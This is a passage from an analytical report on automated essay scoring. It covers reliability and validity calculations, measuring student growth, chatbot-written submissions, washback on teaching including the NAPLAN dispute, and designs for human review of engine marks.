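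A college that gets one mark per candidate would do equally well with human marks or the engine's, because it has to use the marks with whatever errors they contain. If someone paid for a second human marker of the same quality, the reliability of the human marks would rise to 0.78 and their correlation with later grades to 0.55. Doubling the engine's evidence would leave its correlation at 0.51, because its marks have almost no random error left to remove.

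The calculation is easy to misuse. Reliability has to mean the same thing for both sets of marks, but a developer may quote 0.95 from running the engine twice on the same scripts. If the engine's reliability across essays on different topics were 0.70, its corrected correlation would be 0.60, and a fair comparison would also need the human markers' reliability across topics. Even then, consistent marks across topics, which Weigle found for e-rater, may reflect only a student's lasting habit, such as using long words.

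The coursework marks used as the outside criterion also contain error. Powers and colleagues estimated the reliability of the marks on their two pieces of coursework at 0.57. Correcting for this error, by dividing each correlation by the square root of 0.57, raises the two readers' correlation with the marks from 0.38 to 0.50 and e-rater's from 0.24 to 0.32. The correction multiplies both correlations by the same amount, so it doesn't bring e-rater any closer to the readers.

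*Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* describes two possible targets for fitting a scoring engine. The usual target is the mark that raters would be expected to give the essays being scored. The alternative is the mark they would be expected to give the same candidate's essays on a parallel version of the test. Using the alternative makes the engine less likely to rely on features peculiar to one topic. It may also favour the aspects of a candidate's writing that change least, which is a drawback when the marks are meant to detect change.

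### A student's level and a student's growth

All the correlations above concern *level*, or how well students write compared with one another. An engine can measure level well and still be almost useless for measuring *growth*, or how much a student has improved.

Part of the problem is arithmetic. A gain is one mark minus another, so it contains the random error of both, while most of what the student could already do cancels out. If the marks on the two occasions are equally spread and equally reliable,

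reliability of the gain = (reliability of the marks − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the two occasions. Take the engine with a reliability of 0.95, and suppose its marks in September and June correlate at 0.90. The reliability of the gain is 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. Half the variation in students' apparent progress is noise, even though each separate mark is very reliable. Human marks have the same problem, usually to a greater degree.

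An engine's choice of proxies can hide learning. A fifteen-year-old has built her vocabulary over many years of reading and conversation, and one good term of lessons on argument will barely change it. An engine that relies on vocabulary could therefore predict her college grades quite well and still show no improvement when she learns to answer objections. A school that judged the lessons by the engine's marks would drop them, even though she had learned from them.

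The New Jersey figures show why a change in the average mark can be weak evidence about learning. The mean combined e-rater mark fell from 8.25 out of 12 at the start of term to 8.03 at the end. But 603 students contributed to the earlier average and only 273 to the later one, so the fall may reflect which students were marked rather than any effect of the term's writing instruction.

### Better drafts and better writers

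Automated feedback is supposed to help students learn, and the easiest way to test whether it does is to compare a first draft with the revision. If a student adds an example because the feedback suggested one, and the same engine then gives a higher mark, she may have learned to support a claim. But she may also have followed an instruction she will forget by next week, or the engine may have raised the mark only because she made the change it suggested.

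Human markers can deal with the last possibility. *iRULER* (2026), which presents a tool that uses a language model to help people revise against a rubric, used a model to score 192 essays from an experiment with three kinds of feedback. Because the scores might reflect only how well the text suited the model, two expert English tutors also marked half the essays, without knowing which feedback each writer had received. This is a sensible check on the scores, but it can't show whether the writers improved, because the essays came from the revision exercise itself.

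To test whether feedback from grading software helps students learn, researchers need to have them write an essay on a new topic without the software. The control group should write as many drafts as the students who use the software, because practice alone may improve their writing. Suppose feedback raises marks by two on revised drafts and by half a mark on new essays. The vendor can advertise the two-mark gain, but only the half-mark gain is evidence of learning.

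A trial in mathematics shows that AI help can produce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints. This does not make ChatGPT the better tutor, since the gains of the two groups that received hints did not differ significantly.

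AI help can also replace learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. They all then took a test without AI. The table converts the results reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* to a scale on which the group that practised without AI scores 100.

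| Group | Practice problems | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

Even a grading engine that made no errors on the practice problems would have ranked both chatbot groups above the group without AI, although neither did better than that group on the test. Asking the students would not have helped either, because Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

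Pooling many trials may not reveal this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects by measurement tool, duration, platform or model version. The two chatbots in Turkey differed mainly in their instructions, a difference that comparing platforms or model versions would miss.

### Falling knowledge behind rising marks

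The Turkish trial lasted one term, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern over ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform used by millions of students. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use a chatbot, response times showed no such change.

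The researchers then looked at questions on material that students had learned earlier. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. If students would otherwise have answered 60% of word problems correctly, these changes would put them at 53% on supervised tests and 74% on unsupervised tests. A college that saw only the unsupervised results would conclude that its students were getting better at word problems.

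ALEKS does not record whether anyone used a chatbot, so that explanation is inferred from supervised and unsupervised results moving in opposite directions. It is hard to think of another cause for this pattern. The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction, because the supervised estimate comes from 6,698 answers and is compatible with the odds falling by anywhere from 2% to 44%. Several of the researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which has an interest in how people interpret ALEKS data.

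### An accurate mark for somebody else's work

Now suppose that our candidate used a chatbot to write her essay at home, and that the essay deserves its mark of 14. The scoring inference holds, but every later inference about her fails. Unlike gaming, which exploits a weakness in the engine, this problem would remain even if the engine were more accurate. Ofqual's guidance for exam boards, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), warns that AI tools let learners submit material that does not reflect their own knowledge, skills or understanding.

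Suppose marks for students' own essays correlate at 0.50 with their later unaided writing. Then one student in five, regardless of ability, starts submitting essays written by a chatbot. The marks for these essays vary just as much but are unrelated to the student. The correlation across the whole class falls to 0.40, or to 0.37 if the chatbot's essays also score one standard deviation higher on average. The engine's agreement with human markers need not change, because both are marking the same essays.

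It is harder to show how far this has already happened. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared homework with supervised exams in three courses at a university in China. Homework averages ranged from 91 to nearly 100, while final exam averages ranged from 49 to 79. Correlations between homework and exam scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.55, and they conclude that homework increasingly reflects what AI can do.

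Their data don't establish that. They have no figures from before ChatGPT and did not measure AI use. When almost everyone gets full marks for homework, the marks vary too little to correlate with anything. The negative correlation of −0.18 comes from a single class in a course with typical class sizes of 25 to 30, too few students to distinguish it from zero. Students also did much better on the midterm exams, which were supervised too, with averages from 75 to 91. In one calculus class the average fell from 82 on the midterm to 57 on the final. Students had no access to AI in either exam, so a harder final explains that drop better than AI does.

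The largest study of grades, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed the records of 138,386 students at an American university from 2016 to 2025. It tested whether grades rose more after ChatGPT's release in courses that relied on essays, problem sets and other work that AI could do. It found no robust rise and ruled out an average effect above 0.11 on a four-point scale. Earlier studies in Israel and Texas did find rises, though the rise in Israel was only about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100.

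Grades can stay stable even as students know less, because instructors can adjust their standards to keep the usual number of As. Instructors at this university were also moving back towards supervised assessment. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no detectable weakening of the link between grades and the tests students had taken before college, which is reassuring evidence that grades still reflect students' level. Students who arrived stronger still got better grades, but this could happen even in a course that taught them nothing.

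### Whether a model favours text written by a model

If a language model gives machine-written text higher marks than the rubric justifies, a student who submits such text gains an extra advantage. GPT-4 Turbo gave higher marks to TOEFL essays that it had rewritten, but this doesn't settle whether it has such a bias, because the rubric rewarded the kind of vocabulary it had added.

An exam board could test directly whether the engine favours chatbots' writing. Several markers would grade a mixture of essays by students and chatbots without knowing which were which, and the board would then compare the engine's marks for essays with the same average human mark. If the engine gave the chatbots' essays higher marks, they would be getting credit that the markers did not think they deserved. The board should include chatbots from several companies, because a model might favour only text that resembles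 its own.

### Asking students about their work

Detection software cannot supply the missing evidence of a student's ability. Ofqual advises exam boards to treat the software's output as one source of evidence, because it produces false positives and false negatives. Even a perfect detector would show only that the student had not written the essay.

One alternative is to question the candidate about her essay. *Beyond Static Scoring* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a system in which a language model marks an essay against a rubric, drafts up to three questions about it, and marks it again using the answers. The instructor can change the marks and questions at every stage. A question might require the writer to apply her reasoning to a different case. A good one for our candidate would be whether her argument still holds if the main street has the only pharmacy in town.

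Asking students questions about their essays is a promising idea, but the trial could not show that it works. Nine instructors tried the system on sample essays and answers that instructors had written, with no students involved. They could judge whether the questions looked useful, but not whether the answers would separate students who understood their essays from those who did not. The questioning also needs supervision, because a student at home can put the questions to the chatbot that wrote the essay. A student who is shy or still learning the language may understand her essay well but explain it badly.

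Many institutions have chosen supervision instead. Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). Supervision makes it much more likely that the work is the student's own, but it somewhat limits what the work can show. Ofqual gives the example of a research task, which may not assess the full range of research skills if students can't use the internet. It also accepts that using AI may be part of the skill in some qualifications. Students then need one task with AI and another without it, because a single mark for work done with AI cannot separate their skill at using it from what they can do alone.

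### A study that could show an engine tracks learning

Suppose an exam board wants to know whether its engine's marks rise when students learn to argue in writing. It recruits 90 classes of about 25 students and divides the classes at random into three groups. For one term, teachers in the argument group show students how to connect reasons to claims and answer objections. Students in the engine group practise essays and get the engine's marks and comments. The comparison group has its usual lessons.

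Every student writes a supervised essay without AI before the term, at the end of it, and three months later. The board rotates the topics so that an easier topic on one occasion isn't mistaken for progress. The engine marks all the essays, and so do trained markers who don't know which group a student is in or when she wrote. About a fifth of the students write two essays on each occasion, so the board can estimate how reliable both sets of marks are across topics.

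The outside measures come at three months. One is a test with right and wrong answers, in which students decide whether a reason supports a claim. Another is a supervised history essay, which history teachers mark by their own criteria. Neither involves the engine or the exam's markers. The board also keeps the same version of the engine throughout and publishes its analysis plan before collecting the results.

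The board checks level by correlating end-of-term marks with the outside measures, separately for the engine and the markers, and correcting each correlation for unreliability. It checks growth by comparing the groups' average gains, because individual gains are too noisy to rely on and averaging over 750 students removes most of the random error. If about 5% of the variation left after adjusting for the first essays lies between classes, the random error in a comparison of two groups is roughly 0.08 standard deviations. The board would probably notice a true difference of 0.2 but could easily miss one of 0.1.

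The table shows how the board might read a group's gains over the comparison group.

| Engine's marks | Human marks | Outside measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Rise | Students learned, and the engine registered it |
| No change | Rise | Rise | Students learned, and the engine missed it |
| Rise | No change | No change | The engine gives credit for something else |
| Rise | Rise | No change | Students improved only at this kind of essay, or the engine and markers share a weakness |
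| No change | No change | Rise | Students learned something that the essay or the rubric doesn't capture |

The argument group tests whether the engine's marks rise when students learn, and the engine group tests whether they rise even when students haven't learned. The board needs both groups, because an engine whose marks always rose with practice would pass the first test and fail the second. If no group improves on any measure, the study can't show whether the engine works, so the board should choose lessons that have already worked elsewhere.

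The human marks need the same scrutiny. If they fail to reflect the argument group's progress as badly as the engine's marks do, going back to human marking won't solve the problem, and the board should look at its rubric. If the human marks reflect the progress and the engine's do not, using the engine loses evidence of learning, which no agreement statistic would have revealed.

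## Effects on teaching and on how students write

Specialists call the effect of an assessment on teaching and learning *washback*, and it can be good or bad. A one-term trial can show whether an engine's marks rise when students learn, but it is too short to show the washback that develops once an exam board has adopted the engine and teachers have had several years to work out what raises marks.

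### From the engine to the classroom

In 1993 the language-testing researchers Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall asked whether washback existed, because people asserted it far more often than they observed it. They split it into several hypotheses, which *A critical review of five language washback studies from 1995-2007* lists in an appendix. One is that a test influences what teachers teach, and another is that it influences how they teach. Others concern the pace and depth of learning, and people's attitudes. Some of these can be true while others are false. Wall and Alderson's study of a new English exam in Sri Lanka found that the exam changed the content of lessons but did little to change teaching methods.

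Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, counts something teachers or learners do as washback only if they would not have done it without the test and it helps or hinders learning. He points out that good teaching can accompany a poor test, and vice versa. If a school's writing lessons get worse in the year it starts using an AI grader, the cause may be another change, such as the loss of its best English teacher.

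An engine affects learning through what teachers and students believe it rewards, because those beliefs shape what they teach and practise. Suppose the engine in the school-leaving exam gives credit for following e-rater V.2's five-paragraph template. A teacher hears about this at a training day and spends the autumn teaching the template. Her weaker students, who used to write one long paragraph, learn to separate their reasons. Her best student, who would have spent the whole essay answering one serious objection, writes three thin points instead. The class average could stay the same even though the lessons helped some students and harmed another.

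The process can also stop before it affects teaching. If nobody outside the company that built the engine knows it favours rare words, no teacher will teach rare words because of it. But a false belief can change teaching by itself. Williamson notes that if teachers or students think AI marking has altered what an exam assesses, that perception could have effects whether or not experts agree.

There is experimental evidence that such beliefs change behaviour. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, mostly about situations such as applying for a job. People who thought an AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed that an AI would value analysis more. These participants were describing themselves, not writing essays,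 but a student with the same belief might leave a shopkeeper's story out of her essay on the main street, even if the engine would have credited it.

Two school districts in Texas reacted differently to the state's engine. A spokesperson for the San Antonio district told the San Antonio Report, a local news site, that the engine might reward particular words and formulaic construction, in which case teachers could feel pressure "to teach formulaic writing". Tony Perez, an English specialist in the neighbouring Northside district, told his teachers that good writing instruction would still prepare students for the test. Both districts faced the same engine, so if their teaching later diverged, different beliefs about the engine would be one plausible reason.

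An exam board can correct false beliefs about its grading engine by publishing what the engine gives credit for. Publishing this is less likely to lead to gaming if the engine covers writing skills well, because preparing for the exam is then closer to learning to write.

### Campbell's law and inflated scores

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Researchers now call this *Campbell's law*. Campbell himself applied it to schools, writing that test scores may be good indicators of achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but lose that value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

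One result is *score inflation*, in which scores rise more than the learning they are meant to represent. Daniel Koretz, an American testing researcher, measures it by comparing gains on a high-stakes test with gains on an *audit test*. An audit test covers much the same knowledge and skills, but teachers have no reason to prepare students for it. If students know more, their scores should rise on both tests.

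Koretz and Sheila Barron applied the method to Kentucky in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). The state rewarded or penalised schools based on their results on its own tests, which relied heavily on written answers. The audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey with no consequences for schools. The table shows gains in standard deviations.

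| Subject and period | Kentucky's own test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Only about a quarter of the mathematics gains on Kentucky's state tests appeared on NAEP, and none of the reading gain did. The rest may not all be inflation, since the tests differ and schools had more reason to encourage effort on the state's tests. But Kentucky had drawn on NAEP's frameworks when it designed its tests, so more of the improvement should have carried over. The results also show that scores can inflate without automated grading, because people marked Kentucky's written answers.

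For an exam that switches to an engine, a board would need to separate inflation that comes from the engine from inflation that comes from the exam. It can do this by having trained markers re-mark essays from before and after the switch, in mixed batches, without knowing the year of each essay. Then

engine gain − audit gain = (engine gain − human gain) + (human gain − audit gain)

Some inflation affects only the engine's marks, and some affects human marks too. Suppose that over three years the engine's marks rise by 0.50 standard deviations, the human markers' by 0.35 and audit scores by 0.15. Total inflation in the engine's marks is 0.35 (0.50 − 0.15). Of this, 0.15 affects only the engine (0.50 − 0.35), and human marks share the other 0.20 (0.35 − 0.15). Going back to human marking would remove the 0.15, but the 0.20 would remain until the board changed the exam or the rubric.

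The split is inexact because, if the engine leads students to write longer essays and length also impresses markers, the engine causes part of the second bracket too. Comparing schools that use the engine with schools where people still mark the exam would help show this. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an exam that moved from markers to an engine.

An audit of how well students argue could ask them to write to a councillor using three sources, or to repair someone else's weak argument. The board should change the task every year and test only a sample of students, because schools would prepare for an audit that was predictable and had consequences.

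### Formulaic writing and cheap marking

Organisations of writing teachers expect machine scoring to harm teaching and learning. In *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), the US National Council of Teachers of English warned that high-stakes machine scoring would push teachers away from the most important aspects of writing and towards the least important. A related organisation for college writing teachers says that all writing should have human readers.

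An engine can give teachers a reason to teach a formula, as these organisations say, but formulas were common in classrooms long before engines. For *The Testing Trap* (2002), George Hillocks interviewed more than 300 teachers and administrators in five American states about state writing tests marked by people. In Illinois and Texas he found teachers drilling the five-paragraph essay. Kentucky, which assessed portfolios of students' work, encouraged more varied writing, even though its test scores in other subjects had inflated so much. The task and the rubric can therefore produce formulaic writing without an engine. A researcher who finds five-paragraph essays everywhere after an engine arrives can't tell whether the engine caused them without knowing what those schools taught before.

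Supporters of engines argue that cheap marking lets tests include more writing, which gives schools a reason to teach it. Their best example is Texas, which redesigned its tests to include written answers in every subject and grade. The new tests had seven times as many written answers as before, and having people mark them all would have cost an estimated $15–20 million. Because a test with only multiple-choice questions gives teachers little reason to assign essays, replacing it with written questions could improve teaching even if the engine that marks the answers has serious flaws.

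The evidence from Texas can't settle the debate, though, because the state introduced its redesigned test and its new marking system within about a year of each other. Either could explain any change in its classrooms since then. The extra writing also ranges from essays to short answers, and practice at short answers does little for a student who has trouble sustaining an argument.

The other promised benefit is more writing practice. If a teacher no longer has to mark every draft, she can assign more of them, as Ghazali did in Singapore. Classroom research is needed to find out whether teachers in general do this.

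### Classrooms that used engines

Mark Warschauer and Douglas Grimes observed and interviewed teachers and students in four schools for *Automated Writing Assessment in the Classroom* (2008). The software saved teachers time and encouraged students to revise more, but students did not seem to write substantially more or pay more attention to content and organisation. How teachers used the software depended largely on what they already believed about teaching writing.

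The two researchers then followed eight California schools for three years in *Utility in a Fallible Tool* (2010). Many teachers and students thought the engine's marks were unreliable, but the software made students more willing to write and revise. Distrust may even have protected the teaching, since teachers who doubt a mark have less reason to plan lessons around it, but students can't ignore a mark so easily when their graduation depends on it.

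Joshua Wilson and Amanda Czik (2016) found a more encouraging effect on teachers' own comments in *Automated essay evaluation software in English Language Arts classrooms*. Some eighth-grade classes got feedback from their teacher and from a descendant of Page's PEG, and others from their teacher alone. Teachers wrote roughly the same number of comments in both groups, but in classes with the software a larger share concerned higher-level matters such as ideas and organisation, apparently because the software had taken over some of the routine correction. However, the final drafts in those classes were no better.

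None of these studies supports the worst fears about scoring engines, but none found the promised surge in how much students write either. All three concern low-stakes classroom tools, which give teachers little reason to coach students in what the software rewards. The studies also predate current language models, which can comment on a student's reasoning as well as punctuation. It is unclear whether this will lead teachers to spend more time on reasoning or to leave it to the model.

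### Writing without a human reader

Williamson repeats a question from Bennett and Zhang about what happens to students' writing when they know their audience cannot understand or react to it. People normally argue to change somebody's mind. The student writing about the main street has to guess what a shopkeeper would find convincing, and she may stop bothering if no person will read the essay.

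In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) argues that adding a human marker doesn't remove the problem, because students who know that an engine supplies half the mark must still include the specific features it scores, as well as write for someone who reads for meaning. His concern is reasonable, but he supports it mainly with other scholars' arguments and with evidence that engines can be fooled, neither of which shows how ordinary students change their writing.

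In *Effects of Differential Feedback on Students' Examination Performance* (2009), Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith gave college students detailed comments on an essay, telling some that the comments came from the instructor and others that they came from a computer. Students improved their essays by about the same amount whichever source they believed. This suggests that students will act on advice they think a machine produced. The experiment doesn't answer Bennett and Zhang's question, because the students wrote their first drafts before they received the comments.

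In a better test, researchers would randomly assign students to write an essay on the same topic for a teacher, an engine or both, and tell them which before they start. Markers who don't know which group each student was in would then judge how well each essay addresses its readers. Researchers should repeat the experiment every few years, because many students now talk to language models daily and may see one as an audience, which nobody did with PEG.

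### The dispute over NAPLAN

Australia has had the most public argument about a scoring engine's effect on teaching. Students there take NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests, in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Marking about 900,000 pieces of writing took several months, which left teachers little time to use the results in the same school year.

ACARA, which runs the NAPLAN tests, made its case for automated marking in *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015). Four commercial engines marked 339 essays on one topic. Their total marks agreed with those of individual human markers at a QWK of 0.72 to 0.82, compared with 0.79 between two human markers. According to The Educator's *Automated essay scoring ‘as reliable as human markers’*, ACARA's chief executive, Robert Randall, said that parents and teachers would have results within two weeks, which would help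 teachers tailor their lessons. ACARA also said it would examine whether automated scoring affected students' writing and the way teachers taught it.

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, asked Perelman to respond to the evaluation. He objected that it used a single topic and a convenience sample, and that it wrongly said every engine in the Hewlett competition had agreed with markers better than the markers agreed with each other. He also argued that teachers will emphasise long sentences and obscure words if these bring high marks, because "That which is tested will be taught." The union's *Opposition to NAPLAN Online and robot marking grows* (2017) lists "regressive teaching practices" among the dangers he identified.

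ACARA had a good answer to the complaint about its sample. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* (Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz) describes tests of one engine on more than 11,000 essays and twelve topics. On eleven topics, the engine was about as consistent with experienced markers as they were with each other. Markers had also found the twelfth hard to mark. The researchers also altered 46 essays in ways that might win undeserved marks. The engine's marks rose noticeably for 11 of these essays, and the human markers' marks rose noticeably for 10.

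But the altered essays can't show what happens after schools have spent a year preparing for an engine. The programme's three studies covered agreement, resistance to manipulation and practical operation, but not teaching. ACARA could not have observed the effects of a system it had not yet introduced, but it could have recorded what teachers were doing beforehand or tried the engine in some schools first.

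Automated marking might also affect how teachers plan lessons. NAPLAN essays get separate marks on ten criteria, and education authorities encourage teachers to use these marks in their planning. Lazendic and colleagues reproduce an example from a Victorian guide in which about 60% of a school's Year 3 students got only 1 for character and setting, when the most common mark nationally was 2. The guide tells teachers to look up what earns a 2 and work on that. The engine's marks on the ten criteria were more closely related to one another than the markers' were, probably because the same text features contributed to all of them. A teacher using such marks might find it harder to see which part of her students' writing needed attention, even if their total marks were right.

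By September 2017, ACARA was proposing that a scoring engine and a human marker both score every essay, with a senior marker resolving differences, according to iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*. This would have reduced the risk of an inaccurate mark, but it did not persuade opponents. In December 2017, the Education Council of Australia's education ministers decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing. Any change would depend on further research and another council decision, according to a statement quoted in NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now*.

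The council's decision prevented any harm the engine might have done to teaching, but it also meant nobody could find out whether that harm would have occurred. The human-marked test had problems too. Perelman recounts in *Reports and media coverage* that his work for the union in 2017 and 2018 extended to criticising the NAPLAN writing test itself. Rejecting the engine left that test in place, along with any formulas teachers had developed for it.

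### Fewer markers and a fixed idea of good writing

Some effects of automated marking would take years to appear. Many exam boards employ teachers as seasonal markers. A teacher who marks 300 essays sees how students at other schools handle the same question, and learns from senior examiners why one argument deserves more marks than another. She takes that knowledge back to her classroom. Williamson warns that replacing these markers would reduce both the total expertise in the education system and the amount that teachers bring back to schools.

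It could also leave the board without trained people to call on at short notice if an engine fails in the middle of a summer's marking. Training teachers to mark as professional development could preserve the skill, but Williamson doubts that such schemes would keep their priority and funding once the exam no longer depended on them. The size of the loss to teaching is unknown. A board could begin to estimate it by comparing how much students improve under teachers who mark exams and under similar teachers who don't, preferably after allocating places on the marking team by lottery.

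A second danger is that the exam's standard of good writing stops developing. Markers in school subjects apply shared values as well as a rubric, and those values change. Suppose that in 2026 markers give most credit to essays that defend one side, but by 2031 teachers value essays that weigh uncertain evidence and reach a qualified conclusion. An engine trained on the 2026 marks will still give higher marks to essays that defend one side. Teachers who notice will have a reason to keep teaching students to write that way, so the engine could hold back the curriculum as well as the marking.

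Retraining the engine on new marks would solve this only if enough people could still apply the new standard and they marked without seeing the engine's suggestions. If they saw the suggestions, the board would be training the engine partly on the engine's own output. A prompted language model is easier to change, because the board can rewrite the rubric in an afternoon. But somebody still has to decide what the rubric should reward and check that the marks follow it, and losing markers would make both jobs harder.

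Automation could also strengthen expertise. Williamson suggests that washback might be positive if introducing AI led people to think more deeply about what assessments measure and systematically involved teachers in that work. A board might use some of its savings to pay teachers to discuss difficult essays, revise the rubric and write new tests for the engine. It would have to commit that money in advance, because boards usually adopt an engine to cut costs.

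### Measuring washback before and after adoption

A board has to start collecting evidence before it announces the change, because teachers may adjust their lessons as soon as they hear about it. Measuring each of the four steps separately also helps locate a problem.

| Step | What to measure before and after |
|---|---|
| What the exam gives credit for | Changes in the mark when researchers edit one feature of an essay |
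| What teachers and students believe | Their predictions of how much each edit will change the mark |
| What they teach and practise | Lessons that observers attend, and a sample of assignments |
| What students learn | Audit tests and ordinary work in other subjects, both marked by people |

Observers are needed because teachers may describe the lessons they think they ought to give instead of the ones they give. The board can also collect assignments, which exist whether or not a researcher visits, and count how many pieces students write, how long they are, how many are seriously revised, and how many follow the same template. These assignments should include writing that the exam engine will never grade, such as history essays.

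To separate the effect of automated marking from the effects of more writing and faster results, the board could randomly assign schools to three groups for three years. In the first group, students write one exam essay a year and people mark it. In the second, students write one essay a year on the same topic and an engine marks it with the same rubric. The board releases both groups' results on the same day so that both wait equally long. In the third, an engine marks four essays a year and returns the results immediately. Any difference between the first two groups comes from automated marking and what schools believe about it. The difference between the second and third shows whether more writing and faster results bring the benefits supporters promise.

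Washback affects whole schools, so the number of schools matters more than the number of students. Suppose schools' average audit scores, after adjustment for earlier results, have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the student scale. With 50 schools in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 0.15 × √(2/50), or 0.03, so the board would very probably detect a true difference of 0.1. If the second group did worse on the audit than the first but the third did better, the engine would be harming teaching and the extra writing would more than make up for the harm. The board could then try four essays with human marking, if it could afford the markers.

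## Human review, appeals and regulation

Few exam boards can afford to have people mark every essay twice, so a board that uses an engine must decide which marks a person will check. The best choice depends on how people will use the marks, the subject of the last inference in the validity argument.

### From a mark to a decision

In the running example, a student needs 12 out of 20 for the certificate that excuses her from the college's writing course. A two-mark error can change the outcome for a student who deserves 12, but not for one who deserves 18. Suppose the marks students deserve, as judged by a panel of senior examiners, vary around the engine's mark with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then fewer than one in 1,000 candidates who get 17 from the engine deserve less than 12, compared with about one in eleven of those who get 14, as our candidate did.

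An hour of human marking near the cut-off therefore prevents more wrong pass/fail decisions than an hour spread evenly over all the essays. But the board has to re-mark essays on both sides of the cut-off. If it re-marked only those at 10 and 11, every changed decision would turn a fail into a pass, and the pass rate would rise even if the engine had been fair. The plan also suits only pass/fail decisions. If officials judge the school by its average mark, an error at 17 matters as much as one at 12.

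An appeal is another kind of human review, in which the student or school chooses the script. Appeals can uncover errors that a board's own checks miss, such as an essay that the engine misread because of a faulty keyboard. They rarely lead to corrections of marks that are too high, because the people who notice them have no reason to complain. They also depend on families and schools knowing they can appeal.

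### Ways of combining engines with markers

Suppose an engine marks 10,000 essays and makes a serious error on 500 of them. Markers who read those 500 without seeing the engine's marks would get 400 right and make the same mistake as the engine on the other 100. The engine gives each mark a confidence score, and 300 of the 500 errors are among the 1,500 marks with the lowest confidence scores. The table shows how many errors different designs would correct.

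| Design | Essays people read | Serious errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 0 | 0 |
| People mark a random tenth | 1,000 | About 40 |
| People mark the least confident 15% | 1,500 | About 240 |
| A person and the engine both mark every essay, and a senior marker settles large gaps | 10,000, plus the gaps | About 400 |
| A person sees the engine's mark on every essay and can change it | 10,000 | About 200, if reviewers accept half the errors they would otherwise correct |

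Having people mark a random tenth of the essays corrects few errors, but it lets the board estimate how often the engine and markers disagree. Sending the doubtful essays to people corrects six times as many errors, but it tells the board nothing about the 8,500 essays that nobody reads. A board that can afford both checks should do both.

Before it starts sampling, a board should decide whether people must re-mark every script if a checker finds a bad mark that nobody can explain, a question Williamson raises in the Ofqual working paper. If someone finds the cause, the board could re-mark only the affected scripts, but it would then be applying slightly different criteria to them. Routing some essays to people has the same drawback, since two students with equally good essays may get different marks because one wrote in a way that sent her essay to a person.

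Parallel marking avoids much of this, but a person has to read every essay. It also needs senior markers who can judge whether the person or the engine is more likely to be wrong. A board could instead have a person mark some criteria and the engine others, although Williamson warns that the two might both give credit for the same quality.

An engine can also be used only to check human markers, as e-rater is in the GRE. If the engine's score and the marker's differ widely, the board can order a second human reading, or send the marker for more training if large gaps recur. This catches careless marking and drifting standards. It misses any bias that the engine and the marker share, and it can send some groups' essays for second readings more often if the engine scores their writing inaccurately.

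### Reviewers who defer to the engine

The last two designs in the table use the same number of first human readings, but the last one corrects half as many errors. The difference comes from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. A reviewer who sees a 14 next to an essay may look for reasons to agree with it. David DeMatthews, an education researcher at the University of Texas, told the Austin Chronicle that "people stop checking." A reviewer with 300 essays to read may stop reading carefully if the first 50 marks looked reasonable.

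The number of marks that reviewers change can't show whether this is happening. If they change 1% of marks, the engine may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. To find out, a board can put deliberately wrong marks on some essays and have other markers read the same essays without any mark. Then

deference = (mark given after seeing the engine's − mark given without seeing it) / (engine's mark − mark given without seeing it)

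Suppose markers who see no mark give an essay 11 on average, and reviewers who see a false engine mark of 14 give it 13. Deference, the fraction of the gap that reviewers move toward the engine's mark, is then 2/3. It is 0 if reviewers ignore the engine and 1 if they copy it. The board should plant marks that are too low as well as too high, because reviewers may be quicker to correct a mark that is unfairly low than one that is too generous.

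### How Texas marks its STAAR tests

Texas combines random checks with routing on a large scale. In spring 2024, its scoring engine and human markers handled almost 9.7 million answers in the reading and language arts section of STAAR, the state's school tests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary markers that year, down from about 6,000 the year before.

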